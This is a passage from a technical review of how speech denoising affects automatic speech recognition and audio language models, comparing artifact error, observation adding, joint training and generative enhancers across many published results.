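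The proof doesn't cover word errors, and a high signal-to-artifact ratio can't be the only goal, because the untouched noisy recording has no artifact error. So the best weight has to be found by experiment. On the simulated test it was 0.4, which cut the WER from 16.6% to 13.0% even though the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 4.2 dB. On real recordings, Iwamoto and colleagues found that mixing in the original at anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 of its volume lowered the enhanced signal's WER by about a fifth.

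### The artifact-boosted loss

Observation adding repairs the output of a finished denoiser. Ochiai and colleagues also trained one to make fewer artifacts in the first place, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -10\log_{10}\frac{\|s_{\text{target}}\|^2}{\|e_{\text{noise}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{artif}}\|^2}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary training on the signal-to-distortion ratio. They used $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives the power of the artifact error 2.25 times the weight of the noise error's power, because the two errors are at right angles.

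Compared with ordinary training, the new loss lowered the WER from 14.8% to 13.0% on the simulated test and from 30.8% to 22.3% on real recordings. The denoiser got worse by the usual measures of enhancement, with its signal-to-distortion ratio falling by 0.7 dB and its PESQ score falling from 2.33 to 1.94. A team choosing between the two denoisers on listening quality would therefore have picked the one that was worse for transcription. Observation adding helped little further, probably because both methods reduce artifacts by leaving in more noise.

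A network can maximise the signal-to-artifact ratio by returning the noisy recording unchanged, so training directly on that ratio would be simpler but may not remove the noise. When the researchers added a term for this ratio to the loss, the network returned some recordings almost unchanged.

The line between noise and artifact is also partly a matter of choice. The projections can use delayed copies of the speech and noise as well as the originals, so that a fixed echo doesn't count as an artifact. The researchers allowed 512 versions of each signal for scoring but only two in training, because with more, a network could learn to produce meaningless sounds that had a high signal-to-distortion ratio but a very bad WER.

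### Testing the explanation on stronger recognisers

A recogniser that gets 28.7% of words wrong is far weaker than current ones. *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?* (Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the analysis with a recogniser built on WavLM, a large model pre-trained on unlabelled audio. Two later papers tested observation adding with Whisper and with Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia. All three papers used the real recordings in CHiME-4, a standard collection of noisy speech.

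| Study | Enhancer | Recogniser | WER, noisy | WER, enhanced | WER, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwamoto and colleagues (2023) | Conv-TasNet | WavLM-based | 4.8% | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| Cui and colleagues | FRCRN | Whisper large-v3 | 4.99% | 6.89% | 4.78% |
| Cui and colleagues | DCCRN | Whisper large-v3 | 4.99% | 8.79% | 5.25% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | MP-SENet | Whisper-large | 6.48% | 15.75% | 5.86% |
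| Li, Liu and colleagues | MP-SENet | Parakeet | 6.22% | 14.72% | 5.55% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Demucs | Whisper-large | 6.48% | 29.65% | 6.60% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Demucs | Parakeet | 6.22% | 27.58% | 6.10% |

Blending undoes nearly all of the damage in every row, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a blend with enough of the noisy recording in it will always score about as well as the noisy recording. Beating the noisy recording is a better test, and here blends do so by at most 0.7 points, compared with 6.2 points for the older recogniser. A strong recogniser gains much less from a denoiser, even after most of the denoiser's artifacts are gone.

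Cui, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Gap Between Pretrained Speech Enhancement and Recognition Models*, show that observation adding, which blends the noisy recording back into the enhanced one, can fail when the blending weight is fixed. They chose each weight on a validation set and tested two enhancers with three sizes of Whisper, on real and simulated recordings together. Whisper recognised the blend more accurately than the noisy recording in only two of the six pairings. With DCCRN and the small Whisper model, every blend they tried on the simulated recordings gave worse results than no denoising. They then trained a small network to choose a weight for each recording, using predicted listening quality and the word error rates that different weights produce. With these weights, the blend did better than the noisy recording in five of the six pairings. *Lightweight Front-end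 Enhancement for Robust ASR via Frame Resampling and Sub-Band Pruning* (2025) treats observation adding as a routine step before Whisper, with the weight tuned separately in each experiment.

The weight can also come from the recogniser itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, transcribe both versions and compare the recogniser's confidence in each:

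$$\omega = \frac{\text{conf}(y)}{\text{conf}(y) + \text{conf}(\hat{s})}$$

If the recogniser's confidence is 0.9 on the noisy version and 0.6 on the enhanced one, the noisy version gets a weight of 0.6 in the blend. The blend beat the noisy recording in 15 of 18 combinations of enhancer, recogniser and test set. The three failures all involved Demucs with Whisper or Parakeet, where the enhanced version was so much worse that it added little. The method requires transcribing each recording three times, once for each version and once for the blend.

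Neither of these papers measures artifact error or scales it separately, so the evidence that artifacts cause the harm to Whisper and Parakeet is indirect. Chondhekar and colleagues likewise offer artifacts only as a hypothesis for the harm they found. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) also think the likely cause is that large training sets contain noisy speech but not enhanced speech. Their listening test complicates this explanation a little, since the 20 human participants also transcribed noisy speech more accurately than the output of any of five enhancers. Speech lost in enhancement would hurt both people and recognisers, and it also counts as artifact error.

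Two other results limit this explanation. A second person's voice counts as a natural error, but it can still cause many recognition errors. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Parakeet on 265 real recordings with a second voice in the room. Its WER was 23.19%, almost entirely because it transcribed the wrong person. VoxLock, a model that tries to keep only the main speaker, reduced this to 4.99%. The recogniser can process a second voice well, but has no way to identify it as one to ignore. The same kind of processing did harm on calls with only one speaker. Measured against the transcript of the unprocessed call, the WER was 2.92% with VoxLock and 5.58% with Zolkepli's own model.

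A single-microphone enhancer can sometimes help without any blending. Shao and colleagues report that CleanMel lowered error rates on all three of their recognition test sets, with recognisers they did not retrain. CleanMel estimates the frequency grid that the recogniser uses as input and passes it on directly, so it doesn't rebuild a waveform or reuse a noisy phase. On the same real CHiME-4 recordings, FullSubNet, a more conventional enhancer, raised the WER from 13.1% to 17.3%. This suggests that a sufficiently accurate enhancer can keep artifacts small enough that the noise reduction outweighs them.

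### Why several microphones avoid most of the problem

With several microphones, a system can use beamforming, which filters each microphone's signal and adds the results. Suppose two microphones are equally far from the speaker, and the noise at one is unrelated to the noise at the other. Averaging their signals leaves the speech unchanged and halves the power of the noise. The result is still speech plus noise, like a recording made in a quieter place.

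This works because beamforming is linear and its filters stay fixed, at least for the length of a sentence. Filtering a mixture of speech and noise is the same as filtering each and adding the results, so the output contains only filtered speech and filtered noise. A mask's values, by contrast, depend on the recording and change from frame to frame. Neural networks often estimate which cells contain speech for a beamformer, but the resulting masks are used only to calculate its filters. A mistake in the mask therefore makes the beamformer less effective but doesn't delete individual cells from the sound.

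Strictly, the averaged noise is not a multiple of the noise at either microphone, so part of it would be an artifact under the projection for a single microphone. Iwamoto and colleagues argue that it still counts as a natural signal, and it resembles the noise in a recogniser's training data.

Beamforming also has the advantage of using differences between the microphones, which indicate the direction of each sound. A recogniser with one input channel doesn't receive this information, so the data-processing inequality does not rule out a gain. On CHiME-3, an earlier collection recorded with six microphones on a tablet, Haeb-Umbach and colleagues report that a better recogniser cut the WER from 33% to 11.4%, and a multi-microphone front end then cut it to 2.7%. However, many devices have only one microphone, and beamforming can't help with existing single-channel recordings.

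### Training the enhancer and the recogniser together

Joint training adds the recogniser's errors to the loss that training minimises. The recogniser transcribes the enhanced speech, and training backpropagates its errors to adjust the enhancer, the recogniser or both.

Iwamoto and colleagues compared these options in their 2023 paper. Adjusting only the enhancer lowered the WER of the WavLM-based recogniser on real recordings from 9.4% to 3.9%, compared with 4.8% without enhancement. Adjusting both gave 3.8%. On simulated recordings, the adjusted enhancer's signal-to-artifact ratio rose from 9.4 to 10.8 dB, while its signal-to-noise ratio fell from 21.5 to 16.3 dB. The enhancer wasn't explicitly trained to avoid artifacts, so this is good independent evidence that they matter. But artifacts can't be the only factor, because observation adding achieved a higher signal-to-artifact ratio,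 13.3 dB, with a slightly higher WER on both real and simulated recordings.

Other researchers have used a recogniser to guide the enhancer without changing the recogniser itself. *Purification Before Fusion* (2026) trains an enhancer to match the Whisper encoder's representation of clean speech, and reports that such targets tend to help recognition more than matching the frequency grid. Its final version uses a smaller encoder because Whisper slows training too much. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) instead uses Whisper's provisional outputs to steer the enhancer as it runs, and reports lower word error rates than enhancement based on the audio alone.

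All of these methods need access to the recogniser's internal calculations, which a company that buys transcription as a service won't have. They also fit the enhancer to one recogniser and one task. Training the front end on more data is less specialised, and *Elevating Robust Multi-Talker ASR by Decoupling Speaker Separation and Speech Recognition* (2025) found that it reduced harmful artifacts in separated speech.

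Retraining only the recogniser on enhanced speech tests whether the enhancer has removed information needed for transcription. Ochiai and colleagues trained their older recogniser from scratch on Conv-TasNet's output, and its WER on enhanced speech was 12.9%, compared with 15.9% for the original recogniser on noisy speech. The enhancer had evidently kept most of what transcription needs. But their WavLM-based recogniser, after further training on enhanced speech, still had a WER of 8.8%, well above the 4.8% it achieved on noisy speech. Either the enhancer had removed details that only the stronger recogniser could use, or the training was too limited because it left WavLM itself unchanged.

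A retrained recogniser also becomes dependent on its denoiser. The one that achieved a WER of 12.9% on Conv-TasNet's output had a WER of 30.5% on the original noisy recordings, almost twice that of the recogniser it replaced. Training on both noisy and enhanced speech avoided this. The WER was then 15.5% on noisy recordings and 13.7% on enhanced ones, and observation adding lowered the WER on enhanced recordings to 12.3%.

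## What denoising does to current speech recognisers

In the CHiME-4 experiments, strong recognisers did worse on denoised speech than on the noisy originals. Tests with other denoisers, languages and kinds of noise mostly show the same effect. But enhancement helps in some conditions, usually where noise had already made the recogniser unreliable.

### Forty comparisons on medical speech

Chondhekar and colleagues work for EkaCare, a company whose software transcribes medical consultations in India. Its employees acted out consultations, and professional transcribers wrote reference transcripts for 500 recordings. The researchers then added three kinds of noise at three levels each: continuous hospital sounds, short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, and Gaussian noise, which sounds like a steady hiss. With the original, this made ten versions of each recording. Four recognisers transcribed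 each version with and without MetricGAN+: Whisper large-v3, Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and Parrotlet-a, a model built for Indian medical English.

Denoising raised the error rate by 1.1 to 46.6 points in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, including the four without added noise. The table gives error rates before and after denoising at the highest level of each type of noise.

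| Recogniser | Hospital sounds, 10 dB | Short bursts, 10 dB | Gaussian noise, amplitude 0.017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82% → 25.83% | 8.0% → 17.68% | 16.19% → 51.11% |
| Parakeet | 10.86% → 16.79% | 10.05% → 13.29% | 15.58% → 27.48% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.34% → 12.32% | 6.42% → 9.52% | 11.2% → 57.77% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.22% → 9.24% | 3.49% → 6.88% | 7.69% → 22.46% |

The average rise over the 36 noisy combinations was 7.8 points, mostly because of the Gaussian noise. Without it, the average was 3.7 points.

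Parrotlet-a turns sound into activations with the encoder from Whisper large-v3, but in hospital noise its error rate rose by only 5 points, compared with 17 for Whisper. Much of the rise in Whisper's error rate is therefore probably due to its decoder, which writes the text, or to its lack of specialised training in this kind of speech.

The Gaussian results are the least relevant to a real hospital. *MetricGAN+* (2021) describes training the denoiser on read English mixed with noise at 0, 5, 10 and 15 dB. *MetricGAN+/-* (2022) lists the noises in the training data: eight everyday scenes, such as a car interior and a metro station, plus babble and noise with the frequency profile of speech. The list does not include white Gaussian noise, which has equal power at every frequency, so part of the collapse may be because the denoiser never learned to remove it.

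It is also hard to tell how severe the Gaussian noise was, because the researchers set its amplitude rather than the SNR. At the highest setting, the SNR would be about 15 dB for speech with an average amplitude of a tenth of full scale, but only about 1 dB for speech with an average amplitude of a fiftieth.

Whisper's error rate nearly tripled even with hospital sounds at 10 dB, which are much closer to the denoiser's training data. Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, ran MetricGAN+ on the test set that accompanies its training data and on noisier remixes of the same recordings. Whisper large-v3's WER rose from 6.54% to 10.59%. Unfamiliar noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the smaller rise suggests that unfamiliar voices or noises worsened the results in the medical study.

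Chondhekar and colleagues tested only one denoiser, and they added the noise artificially, which leaves out the echo of a real clinic. They never mixed in hospital sounds or short bursts at a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 dB, so their study doesn't show what happens when those noises are as strong as the speech.

### Results with a broken baseline

Islam and colleagues tested SAM-Audio with five sizes of Whisper on 824 noisy English recordings and 929 clips from Bengali travel vlogs. The WER rose in all ten cases, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because in six of them the WER was above 100% before any processing.

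One of the six is the English result for Whisper large-v3, whose baseline WER of 119% probably reflects a decoding failure. On Bengali, the same model had a WER of 65.83% and took 0.44 seconds to process each second of audio, compared with 6.3 seconds for English. A decoder that repeats itself could explain both the slow processing and the presence of more errors than words. de Oliveira and colleagues found such loops in their tests of Whisper, where the WER on one recording exceeded 2,100%. The rise from 119% to 123% after SAM-Audio is therefore very weak evidence about denoising.

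Four usable comparisons remain:

| Language and Whisper size | WER, original | WER, after SAM-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| English, tiny | 16.12% | 26.63% |
| English, base | 10.53% | 21.66% |
| English, medium | 18.65% | 27.43% |
| Bengali, large-v3 | 65.83% | 77.35% |

These rises are all between 8 and 12 points, so the main finding holds. The Bengali baseline is poor but probably valid, since only 24.13% of characters were wrong before denoising, compared with 34.74% after. Islam and colleagues used the smallest version of SAM-Audio and switched off its option to generate several candidates and keep the best, so a larger version might do less harm.

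### How much noise it takes for enhancement to help

Huo and colleagues compared six enhancers on 1,648 recordings with SNRs from −7.5 to 17.5 dB. All six improved PESQ, a formula that predicts listening quality, but only one lowered the WER of Whisper large-v3.

| Input to Whisper large-v3 | PESQ | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 1.61 | 6.54% |
| MossFormerGAN | 2.95 | 6.05% |
| FRCRN | 2.73 | 6.78% |
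| MeanFlowSE | 2.43 | 8.30% |
| FlowSE | 2.65 | 8.83% |
| MetricGAN+ | 2.77 | 10.59% |
| Simple magnitude mask | 2.12 | 12.09% |

MetricGAN+ has the second-best PESQ score here and the second-worst WER, which is unsurprising for a network trained to raise PESQ.

These are averages over all noise levels, so a benefit in severe noise might not show up in them. Mitsui, Aihara and colleagues (2026), in *Downstream-Task-Aware Unified Source Separation*, looked for such a benefit by adding five levels of noise to Japanese newspaper sentences. They used Whisper to compare an ordinary enhancer with one trained for recognition. The table gives character error rates, which count wrong characters instead of wrong words. The rate on clean speech was 5.1%.

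| SNR | Easier noises: none / ordinary / for recognition | Harder noises: none / ordinary / for recognition |
|---|---|---|
| +5 dB | 5.3 / 5.5 / 5.3 | 7.1 / 7.1 / 6.3 |
| 0 dB | 5.6 / 5.8 / 5.5 | 12.5 / 11.5 / 9.7 |
| −5 dB | 7.2 / 7.0 / 6.2 | 40.3 / 34.8 / 24.5 |
| −10 dB | 13.1 / 11.7 / 9.5 | 263.4 / 170.3 / 146.2 |
| −15 dB | 33.2 / 29.2 / 23.2 | 423.1 / 233.2 / 384.7 |

The easier noises were a car, a lorry and an airport, and the harder ones were a station, a supermarket, a rugby stadium and a train. At 0 dB, the ordinary enhancer slightly hurt recognition in the easier noises and improved it in the harder ones, so the SNR alone doesn't determine whether enhancement helps. The recogniser's error rate without enhancement is a better guide. Error rates above 100% are again close to meaningless, so the fall from 423% to 233% shouldn't count as a success.

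Mitsui and colleagues trained the recognition version on a compromise. Let $s$ be the clean speech, $x$ the noisy recording and $\hat{s}$ the enhancer's output. They define a milder noisy recording $y$, with the noise turned down by 5 dB, and train the enhancer to stay close to both $s$ and $y$:

$$y = s + 10^{-5/20}(x - s), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\mathrm{SNR}(s,\hat{s}) - \mathrm{SNR}(y,\hat{s})$$

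An enhancer that removed all the noise would score badly on the second term, so the network learns to leave some in. In English, with noise 5 dB louder than the speech, this training lowered Whisper-turbo's WER from 29.7% to 20.1% in the harder noises and from 4.5% to 4.2% in the easier ones. The ordinary enhancer gave 21.5% and 4.7%, although its output was far cleaner, with a predicted quality of 3.17 out of 5 compared with 1.68. Observation adding, applied to the ordinary enhancer, gave the lowest WER in the harder noises, 18.9%. The researchers also trained one network that can produce either kind of output on request, with almost no loss in either.

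The test noises were new to these enhancers but came from the same database as the training noises, which probably helped. *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (2026) is further evidence that enhancement can help Whisper. Its front end learns how much of the noisy recording to blend with the enhanced signal, and it lowered the WER of three sizes of Whisper on simulated and real recordings. The enhanced signal alone did worse than the blend.

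### Enhancers that invent words

A masking denoiser can only turn parts of a recording up or down, whereas a generative enhancer learns what clean speech is like and creates new speech to fit the noisy recording. When noise has drowned out a word, the enhancer can produce a clearly spoken word that the speaker never said, which researchers call a hallucination. *Grounded Decoding for Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Adaptive Code-Space Grounding* (2026) attributes hallucinations to strong learned patterns of speech, which can override ambiguous evidence in the recording.

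*PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several generative enhancers on 1,000 simulated recordings with SNRs between −5 and 15 dB. UTMOS is a neural network's prediction of how people would rate the sound.

| Input to the recogniser | UTMOS | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 3.26 | 2.60% |
| Noisy recording | 1.44 | 14.35% |
| PASE (generative) | 3.09 | 7.49% |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 2.62 | 9.93% |
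| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 4.09 | 21.32% |
| FlowSE (generative) | 1.74 | 30.13% |
| LLaSE-G1 (generative, language model) | 3.17 | 36.58% |
| StoRM (generative) | 2.55 | 45.94% |

Adobe's product scored higher than the clean recordings for quality, yet about one word in five in its output was wrong. A quality score computed without a transcript or the original speech can't detect a wrong word in a pleasant voice. WER doesn't separate invented words from garbled ones, so it measures hallucination only indirectly. The comparison also favours PASE and TF-GridNet, because the researchers trained both on mixtures made in the same way as the test mixtures.

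The problem is worst in heavy noise. *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found severe hallucinations in enhancers based on language models when the SNR was low.

The errors are in the sound itself, and people mishear it too. In the listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, people transcribed 85.6% of words correctly from noisy recordings. They got 81.2% after the recordings were processed with NCSN++M, a non-generative enhancer, and 69.0% after SGMSE+, a generative one. Yet SGMSE+ output had the highest predicted quality of the five enhancers, by a measure that doesn't use the clean recording.

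PASE reduces hallucinations by starting from WavLM, which learned to predict hidden stretches of speech from their surroundings. Rong and colleagues trained a copy of WavLM so that its activations for a noisy recording matched the original's activations for the clean one. A second network then turned the activations back into sound. An early version of the system had a WER of 7.62% when it started from WavLM's learned weights and 38.62% when it started from random weights. Expectations about speech can therefore help to recover words correctly, provided they are good ones.

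Training can also penalise wrong words directly. Richter, Boeddeker and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-Supervised Post-Training of Generative Speech Enhancement on Real Recordings*, used FlowSE to produce 16 enhanced versions of each noisy recording, transcribed them all with Parakeet, and trained the enhancer towards versions with fewer word errors. The target is a new probability for each possible output $S$, given the noisy recording $Y$ and its transcript $C$:

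$$p^{\star}(S \mid Y, C) \propto p(S \mid Y)\, e^{-\mathrm{WER}(S,\,C)/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly errors count. If it were 0.1, the probability of a version with a WER of 10% would increase by a factor of 2.7 relative to that of a version with 20%. The method needs transcripts but no clean recordings, so it works on real noisy speech.

Training the enhancer on word errors lowered Parakeet's WER on real CHiME-4 recordings from 23.02% to 17.94%, and listeners had no significant preference between the old and new versions. But Parakeet still did better without enhancement, with a WER of 12.48% on the noisy recordings. The gap was wider for Whisper, whose WER was 7.02% on noisy speech and 17.55% after the improved enhancer. The training removed about half of the increase in WER caused by enhancement for Parakeet and just over a third for Whisper.

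### Correcting tokens instead of sound

Some recognisers work on tokens instead of sound or continuous activations. The system computes activations for each short stretch of speech, finds the nearest of, say, 1,000 typical patterns, and passes on only that pattern's number. This makes the input compact, but noise can change which number is chosen.

*Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of WavLM to output the tokens of the clean speech directly from a noisy recording, and compares it with ordinary denoisers placed before the tokeniser.

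| System, CHiME-4 test sets | WER, simulated | WER, real | WER, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token recogniser, no enhancement | 18.6% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| With Conv-TasNet denoising | 21.6% | 19.3% | 3.4% |
| With TF-GridNet denoising | 15.1% | 12.4% | 3.2% |
| With token enhancement | 8.2% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| Recogniser using WavLM's activations, no enhancement | 11.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |

Token enhancement more than halved the errors in noise without reducing accuracy on clean input. It also helped a second token recogniser without further training. A plausible reason is that the output can only be a sequence of tokens the recogniser already knows, so it may contain wrong tokens but not the strange sounds found in a denoised waveform.

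The recogniser in the last row, which used WavLM's activations directly, was almost as accurate on real noise as the one with token enhancement, and it made less than half as many errors on clean speech. Token enhancement had no alignment tax of its own, but using tokens instead of activations had already raised the clean WER by 1.9 points. The enhancer learned from CHiME-4's own training recordings, so its performance in other kinds of noise is unknown.

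Matching the clean tokens more closely did not always lower WER. One alternative corrected noisy tokens without access to the recording. Its output was closer to the clean tokens than TF-GridNet's, but its WER on simulated recordings was higher, at 18.6% compared with 15.1%.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

Researchers usually explain these losses by pointing out that current recognisers have already learned from noisy speech. We can check what this explains using the results of de Oliveira and colleagues. The table gives the percentage-point drop in word accuracy, compared with clean speech, for noisy recordings and for the same recordings after processing with NCSN++M.

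| Listener | Drop on noisy speech | Drop on denoised speech |
|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet | 36.4 | 23.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| People | 9.5 | 13.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Parakeet | 2.0 | 7.2 |

QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0 are older recognisers trained on much less speech with noise in it than Whisper was. They do worse than Whisper on denoised speech, but denoising still helps them because they do even worse on noisy speech. Whisper had lost only 4 points to noise, so even a perfect denoiser could have restored only 4, and a small amount of damage from denoising was enough to outweigh that. The test used just 30 recordings, so the figures are rough.

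Huo and colleagues found the same contrast by varying the strength of one denoiser. They raised each multiplier in FRCRN's mask to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For example, a multiplier of 0.1 becomes 0.56 when $\alpha$ is 0.25, so the denoiser turns that sound down by 5 dB instead of 20. The WER of wav2vec 2.0 was lowest near full strength, falling from 17.13% to 10.20%. Whisper's was lowest at $\alpha = 0.25$, falling from 6.44% to 5.57%, but at full strength it was 6.46%. Both received identical audio, so the difference must lie in the recognisers. The researchers picked the best strengths on the test recordings, which makes the gains look slightly larger than they would be in use.

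Denoising has mixed effects on speech that is hard to recognise for reasons other than noise. One example is speech affected by dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech slurred or weak. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (de Groot, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested three denoisers on such speech before Whisper-turbo transcribed it. On isolated words from one collection, a simple denoiser called Noisereduce lowered the character error rate from 85.6% to 77.2%. On sentences from the same collection, it raised the rate from 22.7% to 38.2%, and two generative enhancers raised it to about 40%. Listeners still rated the enhanced speech as better overall.

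A weak recogniser therefore doesn't always gain from denoising, and the word results are too poor to be useful with or without it. Training Whisper on dysarthric speech helped far more, cutting the error rate on a second collection from 165.2% to 43.0%. Denoising that speech as well brought no overall benefit. The training also raised the error rate for typical speakers in that collection from 9.3% to 25.9%.

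Noise in a recogniser's training data explains why denoising helps little, but not why it does harm. One possible cause is that the denoiser is processing recordings unlike those it was trained on. Li and colleagues took an enhancer trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND, as MetricGAN+ was, and tested it on new recordings from that collection and on CHiME-4.

| Recogniser | VoiceBank-DEMAND, noisy → enhanced | Real CHiME-4, noisy → enhanced |
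|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 3.12% → 2.34% | 6.48% → 15.75% |
| Parakeet | 2.18% → 1.52% | 6.22% → 14.72% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.39% → 8.09% | 42.24% → 30.91% |

Enhancement helped even Whisper and Parakeet on familiar kinds of recording. This is good evidence that strong recognisers can benefit from enhancement, and that they don't fail on enhanced speech simply because it is enhanced. But the denoiser also has to be good. Demucs, a second enhancer with the same training, raised Whisper's WER on the familiar recordings from 3.12% to 3.91%, and MetricGAN+ made recognition worse on the same collection in tests by Huo and colleagues.

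The other possible cause is that the recogniser was not trained on enhanced speech. Retraining on enhanced speech can test this, and it gave mixed results for the two recognisers that Ochiai and colleagues retrained. A study of microphones suggests why. In *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small Whisper model on speech recorded simultaneously by eight microphones, one microphone per copy. On webcam audio, the copy trained on the webcam had a character error rate of 2.32%, while the others had between 2.90% and 4.40%, so the training helped. But the same copy had a rate of only 1.14% on a condenser microphone whose audio was not used in this training. Training on poor audio doesn't restore the detail that the audio lacks. Huang and colleagues did not test enhancement, but the same limit should apply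 when a denoiser has deleted parts of words.

Artifacts fit both accounts, because they are likely to be larger when the denoiser is processing unfamiliar audio, and they do more harm when the recogniser hasn't learned to handle them. Iwamoto and colleagues varied the size of the artifacts separately, but none of these newer experiments does, so the newer results can't show how much of the harm to current recognisers comes from added distortion and how much from missing speech.

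### What developers advise

In its *best practices* for Speech-to-Text, Google Cloud advises customers to disable all noise reduction, because it "typically reduces recognition accuracy" and the service is designed to handle noisy audio. Google Cloud also recommends placing the microphone as close to the speaker as possible and turning off automatic gain control, which adjusts the volume during a recording. Moving the microphone closer works better than denoising because it captures more of the speech, which later processing cannot do.

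This advice is a sensible default and agrees with most of the results at moderate noise levels. But it would have been wrong for Whisper-turbo in the loudest stations and supermarkets that Mitsui and colleagues tested, where even an ordinary enhancer removed more than a quarter of the errors.

Leaving out a denoiser may not be enough to follow this advice. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often apply noise suppression by default, before an application receives the sound. A developer who has never installed a denoiser may therefore still be sending denoised speech to the recogniser, and a test meant to compare raw with denoised audio may actually compare audio denoised once with audio denoised twice.

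## Denoising in front of models that must understand all kinds of sound

The task of a large audio language model (LALM) depends on the user's question, so a sound that is noise for one question may be the answer to another.

### What counts as noise depends on the question

*AHELM* (2025), a set of tests for such models, covers transcribing speech, naming a speaker's emotion, and judging whether two voices belong to the same person. In another test, the model must identify the background noises in a recording of a man speaking while a duck quacks faintly behind him. A perfect speech enhancer would make the man easier to transcribe, but it would also remove the quacking, so the model could not identify it.

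| Question | Where the answer is | What counts as noise |
|---|---|---|
| What did the man say? | The words | The duck |
| What is in the background? | The duck | The man's voice |
| Is this the same man as in another recording? | The fine detail of his voice | The duck, and differences in wording |
| How does he feel? | Tone, words, laughter, sighs | The duck |

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) likewise changes sign depending on which sound a question is about. If the speech has a tenth of the power of everything else, the SNR is −10 dB for a question about the speech and +10 dB for a question about the background. An enhancer that turns the background down by 15 dB raises the SNR for the speech question by 15 dB and lowers it for the background question by the same amount. *SSNAPS* (2026) makes this point about acoustic scene detection, where a classifier identifies the kind of place a recording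 comes from. Speech interferes with this task, so a lower speech-to-noise ratio is better.

An operator who installs a speech enhancer in front of a LALM therefore chooses one definition of noise before the user has asked anything.

### Three front ends on noisy recordings

Luo and colleagues tested three front ends as baselines for their training method, EchoDistill. They added noise at −10 dB to the recordings in MMAU, a collection of questions about speech, music and environmental sounds. The first front end, wavelet denoising, breaks a recording into short wave-like pieces and shrinks or removes the weak ones. The second, spectral filtering, turns down individual frequencies. The third is a neural network trained to denoise. The table gives each LALM's accuracy on the noisy recordings and the change in percentage points with each front end.

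| Questions about | LALM | No front end | Wavelet | Spectral | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Step-Audio-2-mini | 55.4% | −8.8 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| Speech | Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.8% | −7.6 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| Speech | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57.3% | −6.5 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Music | Step-Audio-2-mini | 59.2% | −0.1 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Music | Qwen2.5-Omni | 59.0% | +0.3 | −0.3 | −2.4 |
| Music | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 63.6% | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
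| Sound | Step-Audio-2-mini | 63.5% | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Sound | Qwen2.5-Omni | 58.2% | −1.5 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Sound | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.9% | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

All nine results on speech questions are failed gains. They don't measure the clean-input loss, because the recordings were noisy.

Music and sound scores rose in eight comparisons, fell in nine and stayed the same in one. Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Each domain has about 1,200 questions, and the same paper's confidence intervals for other comparisons on that many questions extend roughly two points either way.

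The wavelet losses on speech are much too large to be due to chance. They probably occur because the speech is weaker than the noise at −10 dB, so a method that removes weak pieces will remove a lot of speech. The denoiser in the earlier 100-coefficient example failed in the same way.

When a question is about environmental sounds, the recording doesn't show whether a passing lorry is noise that the researchers added or the subject of the question, so even an excellent denoiser would sometimes remove the wrong sound.

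The results for the learned denoiser are hard to generalise, because Luo and colleagues cite only a 2019 review of deep learning for audio as the denoiser's source. A reader can't tell which network they used or what data it was trained on.

### The same front ends on clean recordings

Zhang and colleagues also ran these front ends, and an older learned denoiser called SEGAN, on clean recordings. They report the generation success rate (GSR), which here is the share of questions where the model gives the same answer as it did for the unprocessed clean recording. With the unidentified learned denoiser, Qwen2.5-Omni's GSR on music was 76.67%, so denoising recordings that had no added noise changed 70 of its 300 answers.

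Averaging their results over the three LALMs gives the following shares of changed answers on clean recordings.

| Front end | Speech | Music | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet | 5.1% | 6.8% | 7.9% |
| Spectral | 5.2% | 7.9% | 12.4% |
| SEGAN | 8.6% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Unidentified learned denoiser | 7.6% | 16.6% | 18.8% |

Every front end changed the fewest answers about speech and the most about environmental sounds. We would expect this from methods developed mainly for speech. These figures are upper limits on the clean-input loss, because some of the changed answers may have been wrong to begin with.

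Wavelet denoising did the most damage to noisy speech, even though it looks the safest in this table. A team that tested front ends only on clean recordings would have picked the worst one for speech in heavy noise.

### Recognising who is speaking

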